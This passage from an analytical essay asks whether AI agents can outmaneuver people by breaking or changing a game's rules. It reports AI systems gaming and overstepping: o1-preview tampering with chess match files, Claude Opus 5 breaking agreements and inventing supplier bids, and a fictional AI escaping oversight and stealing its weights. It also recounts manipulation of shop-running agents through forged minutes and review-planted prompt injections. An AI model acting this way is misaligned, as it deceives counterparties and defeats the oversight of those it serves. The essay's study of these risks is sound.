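This result supports the optimist argument only in part. It shows that a system can be far better than people on average and still lose to a simple trick, even in a closed game with perfect scoring. But every move was legal, so nobody changed the game, and it was a trained program that found the trick, using about 14% as much computing as KataGo's training. Go enthusiasts and professionals had used KataGo as a practice partner and analyst since 2019, and as far as Wang and colleagues know, none of them had exploited the flaw. Pelrine's wins are therefore weak evidence of human inventiveness, though they illustrate Barak and Edelman's point that people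 can use AI tools.

The adversary could also play as many practice games as it needed against an opponent that never changed, which real conflict doesn't allow. Pelrine's success shows that the trick works without this access once it has been found, but the adversary probably couldn't have found it without that access. Tseng and colleagues suggest that a defender that kept learning while under attack might do better, though they didn't test one.

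### New rules for Monopoly

Neither the camera system nor KataGo could detect during a contest that its training no longer fitted. DARPA set up a research programme on this problem, called SAIL-ON (Science of Artificial Intelligence and Learning for Open-world Novelty). In its launch statement, DARPA (2019) argued, much as optimists do, that AI systems excelled at tasks with rigid rules, such as chess and Go, but adapted poorly to an enemy's surprise actions, changing weather or unfamiliar terrain.

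One of the test games was Monopoly. Researchers at the University of Southern California and Purdue University considered what would happen to a program trained on the standard game if the rules changed (Baker, 2020, *Want to Teach An AI Novelty?*). Players might be able to buy houses without owning a full set of properties, or the game might end after 100 turns instead of when players go bankrupt.

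The second change, which makes the richest player after 100 turns the winner, shows why this is hard. Suppose a hotel costs c and brings in r per turn on average. If we ignore resale value, the hotel is worth buying only while more than c/r turns remain. Training on the standard game doesn't reward a program for counting the remaining turns, so the program would keep building hotels that couldn't earn back their cost. Its moves would all be legal, and it might not detect a problem until it lost.

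A contractor's project summary on Inknowvation, a website that lists government research contracts, defines novelty as a situation that violates explicit or implicit assumptions about the agents, the environment or how they interact. That is close to what "changing the game" means here. The contractor divides the AI program's job into detecting the novelty, characterizing it and accommodating it. Each part needs its own measure, because a program could do well on one and badly on another. For example, it could notice immediately that hotels are no longer profitable but have no better plan. A test of detection has to count false alarms, since a program that raises the alarm in every game will detect every change. A test of accommodation has to compare the program's results after the change with its results before it, or with those of a program that knew the new rules from the start.

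SAIL-ON is more useful for distinguishing these abilities than for showing that people have more of them. DARPA's remark about poor adaptation was its reason for starting the programme, and it describes the systems of 2019. The Monopoly changes are milder than what an enemy might do. They replace one closed game with another, in which the program still has a complete list of legal moves and no player acts outside the rules.

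### Shops run by language models

Because language models can take part in almost any conversation, people have a new way to beat them, which is to persuade them to give up, something no one can do to a Go program.

In 2025, Anthropic, which makes the Claude models, and the startup Andon Labs had Claude Sonnet 3.7 run a small shop in Anthropic's San Francisco office. The model, nicknamed Claudius, chose the stock, set the prices, kept notes and dealt with customers over Slack. Customers talked it into issuing many discount codes, and others then used those codes to get their own prices lowered. It also gave away items, including a bag of crisps and a tungsten cube. An employee questioned offering a 25% staff discount when 99% of the customers were staff. Claudius announced that it would abolish discount codes, but it was offering them again within days.

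Claudius also lost money without being manipulated. It quoted prices for metal cubes without checking what they cost, and it ignored an offer of $100 for six cans of a Scottish soft drink that sold online for $15. It refused, however, requests for sensitive items and for instructions on making harmful substances. Anthropic suspected that training the model to be a helpful assistant had made it too willing to grant customers' requests.

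The second phase used newer models, Claude Sonnet 4.0 and later 4.5. Anthropic also gave Claudius better tools, made it check costs and delivery times before quoting a price, and added a second AI agent, Seymour Cash, to act as chief executive. According to Anthropic's *Project Vend* (2025), discounts fell by about 80% after Cash arrived, the number of free items halved, and loss-making weeks had become rare by the end. But some of the generosity only changed form, because Cash tripled the number of refunds and doubled the number of store credits. Cash also approved lenient treatment about eight times as often as it refused it. Nobody can say how much the newer models contributed, because Anthropic changed so much at once and customers had also begun to tire of asking for deals.

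They moved on to other tricks. An engineer proposed a contract to buy onions in January at a price fixed in advance, and both agents were ready to go ahead until a colleague told them about a 1958 American law that bans onion futures. Few human shopkeepers would have known about the law either. During a vote on a name for the chief executive, one employee claimed without evidence that their whole part of the company had voted for "Big Dawg", and Claudius believed it. When someone suggested the name "Big Mihir", Claudius announced that an employee called Mihir was now the actual chief executive. The people overseeing the project had to take back control.

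The Wall Street Journal's newsroom was a tougher test, because Anthropic didn't control the customers. Joanna Stern, the journalist who hosted the machine, describes what happened in an article republished by the Greek newspaper To Vima. The newsroom began with the older version of Claudius, which stuck to its rules while only a few people were talking to it. Then nearly 70 journalists joined in. One of them, Katherine Long, spent more than 140 messages persuading Claudius that it was a Soviet vending machine from 1962, until it declared a day of free goods. Another accused it of breaking a made-up company rule about disclosing someone's identity in the chat and demanded that it stop charging for goods, and it cut every price to zero. It also bought a PlayStation 5 and a live fish, which both went to the staff for free. By then it was more than $1,000 in debt.

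After a week the newsroom switched to the newer version, with Sonnet 4.5 and the agent Seymour Cash. At first it ended the giveaway and refused requests for lower prices. Then Long produced a document that purported to prove the business existed to bring fun to the paper's staff, along with forged board minutes in which the board suspended Cash's authority and all sales for profit. Claudius passed this on to Cash, and after the two agents discussed it, Cash accepted the decision and everything became free again.

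The forged minutes are the clearest case in any of these tests of people changing the rules. Long used them to change who was in charge of the shop and what it was for, rather than outbargaining Claudius. A human manager would probably have phoned the owners before giving away the stock. As a partial excuse, Anthropic and Andon Labs said the model may have lost track of its instructions because the conversation had grown so long. Anthropic added that this version had fewer safeguards than its public ones.

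Schneier (2026), in *Why AI Keeps Falling for Prompt Injection Attacks*, offers a more general explanation. Even an overworked fast-food worker won't hand over the cash drawer because a customer tells them to. Schneier attributes this to layers of defence that language models lack: general instincts, social learning and job training. He argues that companies can block a trick once they know about it, but can't rule out all the others with current models. The Go programs had the same problem with rings. But people fall for forged documents too, and the newsroom test had no human shopkeeper for comparison.

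It is less clear whether the models of 2026 resist better. In April, Andon Labs opened a real shop in San Francisco run by an AI agent called Luna, which SFist's *New Boutique in SF’s Cow Hollow Is Completely Run by AI* (2026) says runs on Claude Sonnet 4.6. The company gave Luna $100,000 and a lease at $7,500 a month, according to Observer's *Meet Luna, an A.I. Agent Managing a Brick-and-Mortar Store* (2026). People soon tried to manipulate Luna by planting instructions in Google reviews, including one to order $260,000 worth of paperclips. Carat's *The AI Store Got Hacked in Less Than a Day* (2026) calls this a hack, but anyone can post a review, and the attempt works only if Luna follows the instructions.

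The shop lost about $13,000 in its early days, according to bzh.life's *У Сан-Франциско запрацював магазин, яким керує штучний інтелект*, which relays a Bloomberg report. But rent alone is $90,000 a year, so the loss doesn't show that customers are fooling Luna. Most of its known mistakes didn't come from being fooled. It forgot to schedule anyone for opening day. In August it dismissed an employee who had been late for 17 of 23 shifts, and Stan (2026), in *An AI store manager just fired its first human worker*, reports that it had forgotten the policy it wrote itself. Another agent, at the company's café in Stockholm, ordered 120 eggs for a kitchen with no stove, according to Willison (2026) in *Our AI started a cafe in Stockholm*.

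Newer models bargain much harder than earlier ones in simulations. Andon Labs ran Claude Opus 5 against two rival models in a simulated vending business, and it made a record profit of $11,182. *AI Model Cheats Its Way to Top Score in Vending Machine Simulation* (2026) reports that it also broke 11 agreements, and TechRepublic's *Claude Opus 5 Vending Test Shows Profit-Driven AI Risks* (2026) adds that it invented bids from suppliers. A model that invents bids can presumably consider that someone else's bid might be invented. But the test doesn't show that it would have caught Long's forged minutes, and no journalists took part in the simulation.

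### Perception, adaptation and trust

The camera system and KataGo both failed because they misread what was in front of them. The Marines' tricks would probably work much less well now, since current image models have learned from a vast range of pictures and are unlikely to misread a box with feet under it for long. But KataGo suggests that such errors may not disappear. Its blind spot survived years of superhuman play, and it took a program trained for the purpose to find it. A general agent may well have blind spots too, but people might need AI tools to find them.

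AI systems have also become better at adapting during a contest, but unevenly. The camera system and KataGo didn't learn anything while they were losing. Language models can change course within a conversation, as Seymour Cash did when someone mentioned the onion law, and in 2026 the best scores rose steeply on ARC-AGI-3, a set of unfamiliar games whose rules a program has to work out by playing. They are less reliable at remembering a lesson for weeks. Claudius went back to discount codes within days, and Luna, a year later and on a newer model, needed a reminder of its own policy.

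AI agents seem to have improved least at judging whom to believe. Claudius got better at refusing ordinary requests for discounts, but a few forged pages were enough to undo that progress. CBS News' *Your AI shopping agent may not spot a fake online store* (2026) reports a similar problem outside experiments, where AI shopping agents have steered buyers to shops run by scammers. Part of the problem can be fixed without a better model. Andon Labs could have told Claudius to accept changes of ownership or purpose only through a channel that customers couldn't reach, much as banks require a second approval for large transfers.

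It is also unclear how much of this gullibility would carry over to a real conflict. Anthropic blames many of Claudius's mistakes on its tendency to try to please customers. An AI system in conflict with people would have much less reason to believe them. But it would still have to trust some messages, such as orders from its own side and reports from its allies, which people could try to forge.

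## The reply that a more capable agent changes the game better

The reply to the optimists, that a capable enough AI would get more out of leaving the game than people do, also has premises:

1. Real domains contain effective actions that people haven't thought of.
2. A general agent more capable than people finds more of these actions, and finds them sooner.
3. It can carry out enough of them.
4. So opening up the action space widens its lead.

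A single general agent that finds and takes a useful action outside the rules is enough to refute the optimists' premise 4, that an AI can't follow people when they leave the game. AI systems have already broken rules in tests without anyone suggesting it. But the prediction that the AI would win depends on all three of the reply's premises.

Eliezer Yudkowsky and Nate Soares of the nonprofit Machine Intelligence Research Institute do make that prediction. In their 2025 book *If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies*, they argue that humanity would stand no chance against a superintelligence, an AI that exceeds every human at almost every mental task. Kraus's critical review, *The Case for AI Doom Rests on Three Unsettled Questions* (2025), quotes their comparison with a cavalry regiment from 1825 facing a modern military. Part of their reasoning is that a superintelligence could find strategies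 nobody can currently anticipate, in areas of science that people don't yet understand. That covers premises 1 and 2. However, the comparison assumes premise 3, because the modern military already has its weapons.

### Rich domains

Premise 1 rests on the idea of a rich domain. A domain is rich, relative to human intelligence, if it is too large and irregular for people to search for all the best strategies, and if what people know about how it works doesn't let them rule out particular outcomes with any confidence.

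| Domain | Can people search it fully? | Can people rule outcomes out? |
|---|---|---|
| Tic-tac-toe, legal moves only | Yes | Yes |
| Chess, legal moves only | No | Some of them |
| Tic-tac-toe between two players in a room | No | Very few |
| The human mind | No | Very few |
| The whole world | No | Only what known physical law forbids |

Tic-tac-toe allows at most 9! = 362,880 sequences of moves, and people can learn to play it perfectly, so even a perfect machine can only draw against someone who has. Chess is far too big to search exhaustively, but its rules still exclude a lot. For instance, no series of legal moves can get a bishop onto a square of the other colour.

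Tic-tac-toe played in a real room offers more options than chess confined to its board, because the players can also act on the world outside the game. Arbital's *Cognitive uncontainability* describes a hypothetical tic-tac-toe machine that gets online and offers a bystander $20,000 to punch its opponent in the face.

The second condition is a matter of degree. Chemists understand ordinary reactions well enough to say that no agent, however clever, could use them to turn lead into gold. Nobody can state a comparable limit on what a stranger might talk a person into. Not every causal connection is exploitable, either. In an example from Arbital, a pebble thrown on Earth pulls very slightly on the moon, but presumably nobody could steer the moon that way.

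Premise 1 seems true, because every invention was an unknown option until someone thought of it, and it would be a strange coincidence if people had just now found the last one. But unknown options may not be decisive. In September 1944 Germany began firing V-2 rockets at London. No other country had anything like them, and no defence could stop one in flight, but Germany still surrendered eight months later.

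### Plans that people wouldn't recognize

An agent is cognitively uncontainable if people can't work out in advance everything it might do. The usual cause is that the agent is smarter than they are. Anyone who could predict each of Deep Blue's moves could play at least as well as Deep Blue by making those moves.

A weaker agent can be uncontainable too. Arbital points out that an AI that is less competent than people overall might still surprise them by searching a part of the space that they handle badly. Most anecdotes about surprising AI behavior may fit this pattern. Presumably nobody foresaw the Stockholm café agent's order of 120 eggs, but the order didn't give the café an advantage over its rivals.

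There is also a strong form, in which people wouldn't recognize the agent's plan as a solution even if they saw it. Arbital's example is someone in the 11th century who wants to cool a house. This person could understand a plan to bring in cold water from the river and run it over nearby surfaces. They wouldn't recognize a sketch of an air conditioner as a solution, because nobody at the time knew that a gas heats up when compressed and cools as it expands, or that electricity could drive a compressor. If an AI had plans of this kind, people couldn't protect themselves by vetoing the dangerous ones, because they couldn't tell which ones were dangerous by reading them.

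The air conditioner example supports premise 1 better than premise 2. The option existed in the 11th century, in that the laws of physics allowed it. But the cleverest person alive couldn't have found it by thinking, because inventing it took centuries of experiments by many people. People probably haven't become much cleverer since the 11th century, and our advantage over them is accumulated knowledge. So an AI would need a comparable lead in knowledge over its opponents, and better reasoning would provide that lead only if it can replace a lot of the experiments.

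Arbital's claim that almost all real domains are rich is also more cautious than it sounds. Its working version is that readers should allow at least a one-in-three chance that a superintelligence would be cognitively uncontainable, unless its options are extremely restricted.

### Predicting the winner without the moves

Yudkowsky and Soares think people can foresee how a conflict with an AI would end even if they can't foresee what the AI would do. In *Isn’t it impossible to predict the behavior of a superintelligence?*, part of the online supplement to their book, they say they couldn't predict the moves of the chess program Stockfish 17 but could easily predict that it would beat them. They think the same holds for AIs that steer the real world, and that a smarter AI's actions are harder to predict but its success is easier to predict.

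Arbital's *Vingean uncertainty* uses a thought experiment to show that this is not a contradiction. Suppose a weak chess player faces Deep Blue and, before each of its turns, writes down the probability that it will make each legal move. If there are 20 legal moves and she has no idea which it will choose, she can give each one 5%. A second program, RandomBlue, then picks its moves at random according to her probabilities.

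At every turn, she makes the same prediction about both programs' moves, but she expects to lose to Deep Blue and to beat RandomBlue. Deep Blue chooses the move it rates most likely to win, so when it makes a move she thought unlikely, the move is probably better than she realized, whereas the same move from RandomBlue is probably a blunder. She can hold these beliefs together because she can't calculate how a whole game would unfold from her guesses about single moves.

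The example depends on her knowing which program is which. Suppose she doesn't, and her probabilities are well calibrated, meaning that the moves she rates at 5% come up about 5% of the time. Then both programs surprise her equally often, so she has to tell them apart by who wins rather than by how surprising the moves are.

Chess rating systems summarize the results of many thousands of games. Under the standard Elo formula, a player rated D points above an opponent can expect to score 1/(1 + 10^(−D/400)), counting a draw as half a point. That is about 91% for a gap of 400 points and 99% for a gap of 800. The formula doesn't use the moves played. It predicts results well because the ratings come from earlier games under the same rules. Nobody could work out such a rating for a war between humanity and a superintelligence, because there hasn't been one.

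Outside chess, the prediction needs some other support. Yudkowsky and Soares describe the AI as steering the world towards a destination. If being better at steering just means being better at reaching the destination against opposition, the better steerer wins almost by definition, but nobody could know that a particular AI was the better steerer until it had won. The alternative is to measure the AI's ability separately, for example with tests of science, planning and persuasion, and argue that this ability carries over to conflict. That argument would be substantive and might well be right, but it deserves less confidence than a forecast from a thousand chess games to the next one, because it predicts performance on one kind of task from performance on another.

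Yudkowsky and Soares support the forecast with human history. According to AI Frontiers' *Summary of “If Anyone Builds It, Everyone Dies”* (2025), they argue that intelligence made humans dominant on Earth, so a greater intelligence would take over that position. The philosopher Nick Bostrom had earlier drawn a similar lesson in *Superintelligence*. *Superintelligence 8*, a discussion of one of the book's chapters, quotes a review in which the computer scientist Ernest Davis criticized Bostrom for assuming that a large gain in intelligence must bring a correspondingly large gain in power. Human dominance is strong evidence that intelligence can lead to power, but it is a single case, and humans also had hands, language and a very long time.

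Yudkowsky and Soares extend their prediction even to an AI about as clever as a moderately gifted human genius. At that level, the argument depends mostly on how fast the AI could think and how many copies of itself it could make, much less on options that people couldn't have imagined. Being cleverer also doesn't help where people already know the best play, as in tic-tac-toe, or where a player starts from an unwinnable position.

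### Whether skill at searching carries over

Premise 2 nearly follows from Yudkowsky and Soares's definition of superintelligence, because thinking of useful actions is a mental task. An optimist who accepts that such an AI is possible would have to explain why changing the game is one of the few mental tasks at which it isn't better than people. The premise is doubtful for AI systems that are far better than people at some kinds of search but only slightly better, or worse, at others.

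Chess puzzles offer some evidence about what makes a search for surprises succeed. *Generating Creative Chess Puzzles* (2025) trained an AI system to produce puzzles with counter-intuitive solutions. After ordinary supervised training, only 0.22% of a model's puzzles met the paper's standard for counter-intuitiveness. Reinforcement learning, with rewards based on how a chess engine's search behaved on each puzzle, raised the share to 2.5%, slightly above the 2.1% in the existing dataset. Human experts rated the resulting puzzles as more creative and counter-intuitive than composed puzzles from books.

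So a machine can become much better at finding what people overlook if someone rewards it for doing so. But the researchers had a chess engine that can quickly check whether an odd-looking move wins, and there is no equivalent for checking a plan to split an alliance.

This suggests that skill at searching will carry over best to domains where checking is quick and easy. An AI that suspects a flaw in a piece of software can test the idea on its own copy, thousands of times if necessary. It can find out whether a forged letter would fool a particular general only by sending it, and it may get only one attempt. New weapons probably fall somewhere in between, because an AI could simulate parts of a design but would have to build and test the rest.

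Kraus has a related doubt about how quickly a superintelligence could advance science. It might think thousands of times faster than a person, because the switches in computer chips flip much faster than neurons fire, but its experiments would still have to wait for cells to grow. If experiments take up a fraction f of a project's time, and the AI speeds up everything else by a factor of k, the whole project speeds up by a factor of 1/(f + (1 − f)/k). With f = 0.3 and k = 1,000, the project goes only about 3.3 times faster.

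Kraus reports that Yudkowsky and Soares reply that they expect a superintelligence to cut the time experiments take. It would get more out of existing data, replace some experiments with simulations, overengineer its designs to allow for what it doesn't know, and use its first experiments to build faster laboratories. If experiments took only 1% of the original project's time, the project would go about 91 times as fast. Kraus grants that the gains could be very large, but doubts that something like a microscopic self-replicating factory would be easy to invent, especially for a system only moderately superhuman.

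People and AI systems would probably also search different parts of the action space. An AI that found twice as many useful actions as people could still miss one that they found, perhaps because it depends on something only people in a particular town know. Openness widens the AI's lead only if the AI's new options are worth more than people's, and finding more options doesn't guarantee that.

### The conquest of Mexico

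No AI has fought a war against humanity, so people who think one could win often cite Hernán Cortés as a precedent. According to Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest in the New World*, a history textbook, he set out in 1519 with 600 men, 16 horses and 10 cannon. By August 1521 he had conquered the Aztec capital. *Precedents for the Unprecedented*, an essay on historical parallels to worries about superintelligence, attributes his success to timing, alliances with discontented subject peoples, and the calculated use of terror. It argues that a superintelligence would have a far larger advantage in foresight than Cortés had.

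Cortés changed the game by entering the capital, Tenochtitlan, as a guest and then taking its ruler, Montezuma, hostage, but that didn't win him the empire. In the summer of 1520 the Mexica drove the Spaniards out of the city and killed hundreds of them. According to Christianity Today's *Hernando Cortés*, he retook the city the next year with new Indian allies after a three-month siege.

Most of the besiegers were local people, many of them from Tlaxcala, an old enemy of the Mexica. The Spaniards also surprised the Mexica by putting thirteen small warships on the lake that surrounded the city. The Mexica had probably never imagined such ships, but the Spaniards could not have used them without the thousands of Tlaxcalan porters who carried the timbers over the mountains.

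Smallpox also killed thousands in the city. Macmillan's *Spaniards Conquer Indian Empires* gives the disease as much weight as military resources and strategy in the capital's fall, and no Spaniard had planned it. Critics say this undermines the analogy because it attributes to cunning what was done by disease. Defenders reply that Portuguese captains seized ports around the Indian Ocean in the same period without such help from disease. They add that even if disease took away 90% of an empire's strength, a side outnumbered 10,000 to 1 would still be outnumbered 1,000 to 1.

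The critics reply that power shrinks faster than population. If nine people in ten die, the chain of command collapses too, and the survivors may hardly be able to act as a state. That seems right in general, but it doesn't fit the siege of 1521 well. Estimates of losses near 90% cover about a century of epidemics, and the Mexica were still organized enough to hold out for three months.

Historians tend to cite a combination of causes. Macmillan's *Spanish Conquest of the Aztec and Inca Empires* lists the boldness of the conquistadors, their firepower and horses, and divisions within both empires. The effect of inventiveness can't be separated from the effects of the horses, the allies and the smallpox. But the conquests show that a small force can defeat a huge empire without starting out more powerful, if it can use other people's power for its own ends.

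Peru is a better case for the reply. The Inca ruler Atahualpa had an army of about 40,000 men nearby and thought he had little to fear from a few hundred Spaniards under Francisco Pizarro. They ambushed and captured him, collected an enormous ransom in gold, and executed him in 1533. Much of their success came from a single action that he hadn't expected. But Pizarro also benefited from a civil war and local allies, and he knew what Cortés had done in Mexico. His advantage may have come as much from experience as from invention. A present-day AI would have read about both men, but it would have no experience of conquest itself.

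Famous conquests are also a biased sample. In 1528 Pánfilo de Narváez landed in Florida with the same kinds of weapons Cortés had used. Of the several hundred men he led inland, four survived.

### Having the means

An AI could satisfy the first two premises, and so refute the optimists' premise 4, but still lose because it lacked the means to carry out its ideas. The atomic bomb is a clearer example of this gap between idea and means than Mexico. In 1930, almost anyone would have thought it absurd that pushing two inert lumps of metal together fast enough could destroy a city. Chemists in Berlin discovered nuclear fission in December 1938, but Germany never came close to building a bomb. The United States built one with about $2 billion and more than 100,000 workers. It was already winning the war against Japan when it used the bomb.

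AI Frontiers suggests that an AI without a body could get money to pay people, blackmail them with stolen secrets, or break into the systems that run critical infrastructure, and eventually it might control robots. Yudkowsky and Soares point to Truth Terminal, a language model with an account on the social network X, which asked its followers for money to hire a server. By September 2025 it held more than $50 million in cryptocurrency from their donations. So an AI can attract money, at least from people who like it, but one in open conflict with people would have a harder time finding donors and would still need someone to do its physical work.

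Kraus argues against premise 3 by going through the book's fictional takeover. In the story, an AI called Sable gets past its safeguards, steals its own weights, runs a copy that nobody monitors, gains access to biolabs, starts a pandemic, makes itself superintelligent and invents microscopic factories. Kraus sees many of these steps as chances to stop it. AI companies could guard the weights better, biolabs could tighten their security, and cheap language models could check everything a more capable AI writes for signs of plotting. Other AI systems might also oppose Sable, although Yudkowsky and Soares expect AI systems to side with each other against people.

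Suppose Sable has an 80% chance of succeeding at each of the seven steps, independently of the others. Its chance of completing them all is 0.8⁷, or about 21%. Now suppose it's inventive enough to find a second, independent way past every obstacle that is equally likely to work. Its chance at each step rises to 1 − 0.2² = 96%, and its overall chance to about 75%. Invention could make up for limited means in this way, and this is probably the best argument for going from premise 2 to premise 3. But the two ways have to be independent. If both need the same server, switching it off blocks them both.

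## What AI systems do when rules are unstated or breakable

To change the game, an agent first has to understand its situation, including any unstated rules. It also has to act outside the rules it was given and, where the options can't all be listed, think of some worth trying. AI systems have recently become very good at learning unstated rules, and they sometimes break stated ones without being asked. There is much less evidence about how inventive they are in open-ended conflict, partly because it is hard to tell who won.

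### Puzzles without instructions

The best test of learning unstated rules is ARC-AGI-3, which the ARC Prize Foundation released in March 2026. *ARC-AGI-3* (2026) describes it as a set of small video games, called environments, that come with no explanation of what the controls do or what counts as winning. The player sees a grid of 64 by 64 cells in up to 16 colours and takes one action at a time. Each environment uses some of the same controls: five keys, an undo key and a click on any cell. The first level is easy and shows how the game works, and later levels require the player to combine what they have learned.

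The designers avoided words, numbers, cultural symbols and anything resembling an existing game, so that knowing a lot about the world wouldn't help. A player needs only basic ideas, such as that objects persist, that things fall, and that some objects pursue goals. Luck doesn't help much either, because apart from the introductory levels, the designers accepted only levels that a program acting at random would solve at most once in 10,000 tries.

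For comparison, the foundation paid 486 members of the public to try candidate environments. Ten people attempted each environment, and it qualified only if at least two of them completed every level on their first encounter. The foundation's statement that humans can solve 100% of the environments means that each one passed this test, not that a typical person can solve them all. As many as eight out of ten people may have failed at some of them.

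An AI scores (h/a)² on a level, where a is the number of actions it takes to complete the level and h is roughly the median number among people who completed it. It gets a small bonus for taking fewer actions than h. If h is 10, an AI that takes 20 actions scores 25%, and one that takes 100 scores 1%. Later levels carry more weight, so in an environment with five levels, an AI that matched people on the first two and then got stuck would score (1 + 2)/(1 + 2 + 3 + 4 + 5) = 20%.

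The scores rose very quickly:

| Date (2026) | Model | Score | What the model remembers between actions |
|---|---|---|---|
| March | Claude Opus 4.6 | 0.50% | Its written replies |
| July | GPT-5.6 Sol | 7.78% | Its written replies |
| July | Claude Opus 5 | 30.16% | Its written replies |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | Notes it chooses to keep |
| September | GPT-6 Astra | 99.9% | Its earlier reasoning, with long histories compressed |
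| November | GPT-6.2 | 100% | Not stated |

The March score is the foundation's corrected figure from April. The Decoder's *ARC-AGI-3 offers $2M to any AI that matches untrained humans* had first reported a best score of 0.37%, for Gemini 3.1 Pro. The July record is a partial measurement because the foundation had little time for testing and ran Opus 5 at only one reasoning setting, according to ARC Prize's *Claude Opus 5* (2026). By November, ARC Prize's *Results* page also listed Gemini 4 Carbon at 99.09% and Claude Fable 5.2 at 97.72%. These figures probably come from the more generous set-up, because the page lists GPT-6 at 99.95%, so they shouldn't be compared with the 62.7%.

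The two September scores came from the same model in two harnesses, the software that connects a model to a task. The Standard harness treats every company's model alike, and a model has to write down anything it needs later. The Provider Adapter harness uses the memory features the model's maker designed for it. The Decoder's *OpenAI claims GPT-5.6 Sol beats Opus 5 on ARC-AGI-3* reports that OpenAI had objected in July that the official set-up discarded GPT-5.6 Sol's reasoning after each action. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) describes a game in which no frontier model had got past the first level until GPT-5.6 Sol, with its memory features turned on, completed all six levels.

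The Standard harness is better for comparing models and measuring progress since March. The higher figure seems more relevant to what an AI could do in a conflict, because nobody would expect the AI to give up its memory, and people taking the test didn't have to give up theirs.

GPT-6 Astra also learned efficiently. With the provider's harness, it used fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels, and about half as many on average, according to ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*. Before launch, the foundation had expected efficiency to keep separating people from machines, because an AI might solve a game but need far more exploration. The best early entries did rely on extensive exploration. The program that won a 2025 preview competition learned which actions changed the picture and searched through as many of them as it could. Astra instead recorded object positions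 and inferred rules in its own compact notation, then planned a sequence of actions.

Older game-playing programs generally couldn't do this without more training. *AI for Games in the Foundation Model Era* (Luo, Li and colleagues, 2026) distinguishes mastering one game from transferring to another. DreamerV3, for example, used the same training settings on more than 150 tasks but learned a separate policy for each. Astra, by contrast, used the same trained model in all the ARC-AGI-3 environments.

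The result also bears on Roli and colleagues' coconut argument, in which a robot has to rely on luck because it can't tell whether a step has brought it closer to its goal. An ARC-AGI-3 player has much the same problem, since nobody states the goal and random play almost never reaches it. Astra still reaches it in fewer actions than most people. Roli and colleagues could reply that the puzzles use a few ideas, such as symmetry and gravity, that the model had already learned. But people also know these ideas before they take the test.

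Some of the progress may come from practice on similar puzzles. The foundation believes this happened with its two earlier tests. In one run, Google's Gemini 3 used the correct numbers for the puzzle's colours although nobody had told it the numbers. The foundation keeps the scored environments of ARC-AGI-3 private and made them different from the public ones, but a company could still train a model on thousands of imitations. The Decoder's *Anthropic's Opus 5 blows past Fable 5 and GPT-5.6 Sol* reports that Opus 5 gained less on another private set of puzzles, and did worse than its predecessor Opus 4.8 when those puzzles combined rules in a less familiar way.

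### What the puzzles leave out

An ARC-AGI-3 environment is a closed game with hidden rules. A player has at most 5 + 1 + 64 × 64 = 4,102 actions, fewer than the 4,672 that AlphaZero could represent in chess. The same action in the same situation always has the same effect, nothing changes while the player is thinking, and the designers made sure a solution exists. The rules also stay the same after the player works them out, so performance on the test is weak evidence of how well a player would notice a rule change mid-game, which DARPA tried to measure in its Monopoly experiments.

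The most important thing missing is an opponent that adapts. One environment, a maze called tu93, has guards and moving patrols. In a separate trial where Astra could write and run its own code, Astra built a small program to predict where the patrols would go, which worked because they follow fixed rules. A human patrol that kept losing track of an intruder would probably change its route and might start to leave false tracks.

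ARC Prize says the test doesn't represent the complexity and open-endedness of the real world, and it doesn't claim that Astra has general intelligence. It also found no evidence that Astra tried to break out of its enclosed computing environment in the trial with code. This is reassuring, but Astra could win those games by playing them, so it had little reason to break out.

### Loopholes inside a simulation

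Programs have been finding loopholes in games for decades. Eurisko, a program by the computer scientist Douglas Lenat, won a national tournament of the science-fiction wargame Traveller in 1981. Each entrant designed a fleet on a budget of a trillion credits, under long, complicated rules. Eurisko simulated battles overnight, and Lenat reviewed the results in the morning and removed bad ideas. Most human players brought a modest number of large, fast ships. Eurisko's fleet had 96 ships, nearly all slow and heavily armed, along with a tiny craft that opponents could hardly hit.

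For 1982 the organisers changed the rules to reward more agile fleets. Eurisko won again, partly with a plan to destroy its own ships once they were damaged, because the slow ships lowered the fleet's average agility. The organisers then told Lenat they would stop holding the tournament if he entered and won a third time, and he withdrew.

Eurisko is a popular early example of machine creativity. Its fleets were surprising but legal, so it never changed the game in the sense used here. The organisers changed it twice, first with new rules and then by threatening to cancel the tournament. Eurisko could respond to the new rules because it had time to run more battles before the next tournament, but it had no response to the threat. Lenat gave himself about 60% of the credit for the 1981 victory and Eurisko about 40%, and thought neither could have won alone.

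OpenAI's hide-and-seek experiment shows what happens when the opponent can learn too. Bowen Baker and colleagues described it in *Emergent Tool Use From Multi-Agent Autocurricula* (2019). Two teams of simulated agents played in a space with movable boxes, walls and ramps. The hiders earned a point whenever all of them were out of the seekers' sight and lost one otherwise, and the seekers' score was the reverse. Nobody rewarded the agents for using objects, but over hundreds of millions of games each team found new ways to use them:

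- After about 25 million games, the hiders had learned to build shelters from boxes and lock them in place.
- The seekers learned to climb over the walls with ramps, and the hiders responded by locking the ramps away before the seekers could move.
- After about 380 million games, the seekers had learned to climb onto a box and ride it across the floor to the shelter. The designers hadn't planned for this. It worked because an agent could push itself along even when it wasn't standing on the ground.
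- The hiders responded by locking every box before they built their shelter.

The seekers' ride is a typical loophole, because the software allowed it but its designers hadn't intended it. Hiders also found a flaw in the simulated physics that let them push ramps out of the play area. Again, agents could do only what the software allowed, and when some hiders ran off with a box, the designers added a penalty for leaving the area.

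The hide-and-seek games are better evidence about conflict than a puzzle is, because each loophole had to work against a team that was adapting. But the hiders adapted very slowly. They lost millions of games before finding each answer, while a person who saw someone ride a box across the room would probably think of locking the boxes at once. Game-playing systems of the time made up for slow learning with far more practice than a real conflict allows.

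### Tampering with a chess match

Language models need much less practice to find a way around the rules. In *Demonstrating Specification Gaming in Reasoning Models* (2025), Alexander Bondarenko and colleagues at Palisade Research, a nonprofit that studies dangerous AI abilities, asked models to win at chess against an engine far too strong for them. The models played through a computer system that also held the match's files, so a model could try to win by playing moves or by interfering with the match itself.

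OpenAI's o1-preview tried to interfere in 37% of its games, and DeepSeek R1 in 11%, without any hint that they should. Only o1-preview won that way, in about 6% of its games, or roughly one attempt in six. Other models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, tried it only after the researchers nudged them, for example by saying that normal play wouldn't work.

In the example of the chess match in a real room, this is like switching two pieces while the opponent looks away, which goes beyond a surprising legal move. AlphaZero couldn't have done it. The experiment therefore refutes the optimists' claim that an AI can't leave the game, at least for a general agent with access to a computer.

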